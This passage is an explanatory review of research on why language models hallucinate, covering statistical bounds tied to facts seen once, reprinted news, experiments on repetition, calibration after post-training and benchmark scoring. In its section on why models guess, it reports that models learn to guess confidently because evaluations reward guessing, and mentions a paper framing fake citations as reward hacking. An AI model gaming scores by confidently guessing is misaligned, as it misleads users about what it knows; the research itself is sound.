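A model can avoid these falsehoods by being badly calibrated. If it only repeated statements from its training text, and all of them were true, it would never hallucinate. But it would assign zero probability to the 20 per cent of future statements that are new, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero.

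The fourth assumption is the most doubtful, because people are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch every day, that lunch is easy to guess, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that one version of the bound rules nothing out when the training collection is large enough. Avoiding this requires the further assumption that all unseen statements also have the same expected frequency in the text.

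### Local news and reprinted news

Kalai and Vempala mention notes of public meetings as text full of facts that appear nowhere else. They didn't study newspapers, but local news is similar, because only one newspaper may report how a councillor voted or what a witness said about a fire.

If 60 per cent of the facts in a collection of local news appear only once, a well-calibrated base model that writes local news should invent at least nearly 60 per cent of its facts, however carefully the editors checked the originals. The model shouldn't become less reliable on capital cities, because the bound applies separately to each type of fact. Leaving local news out of the training data wouldn't help a user who asks about a council vote, since the model would then have no information about it.

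Reprinting lowers *M* without reducing the number of missing facts. If a second newspaper reprints every story, no fact appears only once and *M* falls to zero, but the copies add no new facts, so the collection is missing as many as before. *M* no longer estimates that number correctly because the theorem requires independent samples, and reprints aren't independent. Separate reporters covering the same event come closer to meeting this requirement.

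Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing details such as the actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50 per cent.

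Counting about 6 per cent of the records twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases but made calibration worse, because the model gave the repeated facts too much probability. Repeating every record has no effect, since doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

News agencies create the same kind of imbalance, because newspapers reprint national stories far more often than reports of council meetings. If the result carries over, a model trained on reprinted news should make up fewer facts but be overconfident about the most reprinted stories. It would also assign more probability to any errors in those stories.

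The results for larger models depended on the model's design and on when the repetition occurred. Miao and Kearns finetuned four models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40 per cent. In two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition near the end increased hallucinations, but repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. These models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies followed a few fixed templates, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is uncertain.

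Developers usually remove duplicate documents before pretraining, which would undo some of the effect of reprinting. Miao and Kearns think removing every duplicate may be a mistake, though they warn that too much repetition could make a model worse at applying general rules.

### Why models guess

The first version of the theorem covered only text that a model writes without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to questions and to training text that includes replies such as "I don't know". They start from the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one:

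share of statements that are false ≳ 2 × share of statements misclassified

The second figure comes from using the model's probabilities to sort an equal mixture of true and false statements. For a birthday the model has never seen, this sorting can't beat chance, so it's wrong half the time. Doubling this gives an error rate close to 100 per cent, as expected with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

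In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply this result to cleaning up training text. They conclude that removing errors and adding examples of "I don't know" wouldn't prevent most hallucinations. This is a strong argument against expecting fact-checked text to stop a model from inventing details. It doesn't apply to misconceptions such as the one about coughing, which they treat separately as errors copied from training text.

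Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They think models still guess because developers choose and tune them using tests that reward guessing. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

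OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with the penalty | −4 | −51 |

The model that guessed on almost every question looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

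The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and no answer scores 0, answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model with an 80 per cent chance gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2.

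Kalai and colleagues tried this in 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At the 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. Developers have since released newer models, which may be better at choosing when to answer.

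*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) replies that this account names two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them experimentally. It compares questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable ones. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but an honest answer would be different. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is more optimistic, though its result requires a condition on input lengths.

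### Confident wording

Edited prose might teach a model to sound certain even when it doesn't know the answer. An article about a bridge usually gives the opening date without hedging, because the writer looked it up. A writer who couldn't find the date would probably leave it out. The training text therefore contains many confident dates and few admissions of ignorance, and a model learns to predict a date even for a bridge it has never read about.

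Suppose 95 per cent of articles that date a bridge state the year plainly and 5 per cent write "around". A model that reproduces this pattern will state the year plainly 95 per cent of the time, even when its best guess has a probability of only 0.3. Its wording reflects how certain the writers were, whatever probability the model assigns to the year. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point in a footnote, that a model is unlikely to break off and write that it has no idea if its training text has no such retractions.

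Forum posts contain more phrases such as "I think" and "not sure" than edited text does, but training on them wouldn't necessarily improve a model's calibration. A forum user who writes "I don't know" is describing gaps in their own knowledge, which may differ from the subjects the model gets wrong. A model could learn to hedge on subjects where people often hedge, such as the causes of a rare disease. This would help if the model is also unreliable on those subjects, but the model wouldn't learn to hedge about an obscure date if every writer who mentions it looked it up and stated it plainly.

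Edited text also doesn't always sound more certain than other text. Research papers often hedge their conclusions with "may" or "suggests", and newspapers attribute claims to the police or an official. An editor can delete a hedge to shorten a sentence or add one to avoid a libel suit. The unedited, anonymous message about coughing and Duranty's denial of the famine in *The New York Times* were both completely confident. To test whether editing itself makes text sound more certain, researchers would have to compare the number of hedges in drafts and published versions.

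Slocum and colleagues found that direct wording made a model more likely to adopt a planted falsehood, but they didn't measure how confident its answers sounded. A cleaner test would train one model on plain statements and another on the same statements with hedges, then ask both about facts that neither had seen. If the first model sounded more certain but the probabilities behind its answers were no higher, the wording of the training text would be responsible for the difference in how certain they sounded.

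Post-training may affect a chatbot's tone more than either kind of pretraining text does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings can learn to sound certain even if much of its pretraining text was cautious.

### Calibration before and after post-training

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published charts (reprinted by Kalai and Vempala) of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other models.

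*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-trained versions. On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 per cent. Putting the questions in the standard chat format, which marks who is speaking, raised ECE by another 2.7 per cent. Chatbot users therefore usually use a less calibrated version of a model.

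The method of post-training also matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests whether models are calibrated on the meaning of an answer, whatever its wording. Nearly all the base models were when they answered without working through the problem first, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. The study then compares three related models:

- Mistral 7B, a base model
- a version finetuned on sample answers
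- the finetuned version after further training on which of two answers is better

Only the model trained on preferences was badly calibrated. Next-token prediction and finetuning on sample answers both use a loss that is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Training on preferences doesn't use such a loss, so it can push the probabilities away from those frequencies.

Base models are not well calibrated on every task. When they wrote out their reasoning on maths problems, they were poorly calibrated and tended to be underconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that base models are also miscalibrated over longer passages, when they continue Wikipedia articles, stories or computer code. The error shrinks as models get larger, but more slowly for some kinds of text than others. These differences are between the texts the models were tested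 on, so they don't show what training on Wikipedia would do.

Even if edited text improved a base model's calibration, it might also be of little use to chatbot users once post-training has changed the model's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to estimate how likely the answers of five post-trained Qwen3 models were to be right. This worked worse than asking the post-trained model the same question several times and checking how often its answers agreed.

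### Comparing models trained on different text

A direct test would compare the calibration of models trained with and without edited text, but no such comparison has turned up. Neither the Norwegian nor the Swiss researchers measured calibration.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how edited text affects calibration in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text. Some mixtures used FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational value, and others used RefinedWeb, a more general collection of web pages. They then looked at whether each model was more confident on the tests where it was more accurate.

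On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the results depended on the size of the model:

| | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with FineWeb-Edu | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Change in the correlation between confidence and accuracy | −0.80 | +0.16 |

In both cases, accuracy and this measure of calibration moved in opposite directions. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one, while the correlation fell slightly.

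This correlation is a poor substitute for ECE. If a model gets 40, 50 and 60 per cent right on three tests with average confidence of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 30 points on each test. The category in the table also has only four tests, so one unusual score can change the correlation a lot. The comparison also measures the effect of an educational filter rather than editing.

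The study gives some evidence on whether such differences last. The researchers finetuned every model on the same sample instructions and compared its confidence and accuracy before and after. Across the nine mixtures, the average correlation for confidence was about 0.7 in the smaller models and 0.4 in the larger ones, while the correlation for accuracy rose from about 0.5 to 0.6. If the trend continues in bigger models, the choice of pretraining text will have a more lasting effect on what a chatbot gets right than on how confident it is.

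*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found that source labels, another possible way to help a model use edited text, made no significant difference to calibration. The experiment used artificial languages, in which no statement is true or false.

The effect of editing on calibration is therefore still a prediction. Where a base model already gets answers right but with too little confidence, edited text should improve its calibration about the world by removing scattered errors. Calibration should get worse where editors agree on a falsehood. Neither change would stop the model from inventing details about events that only one newspaper covered.
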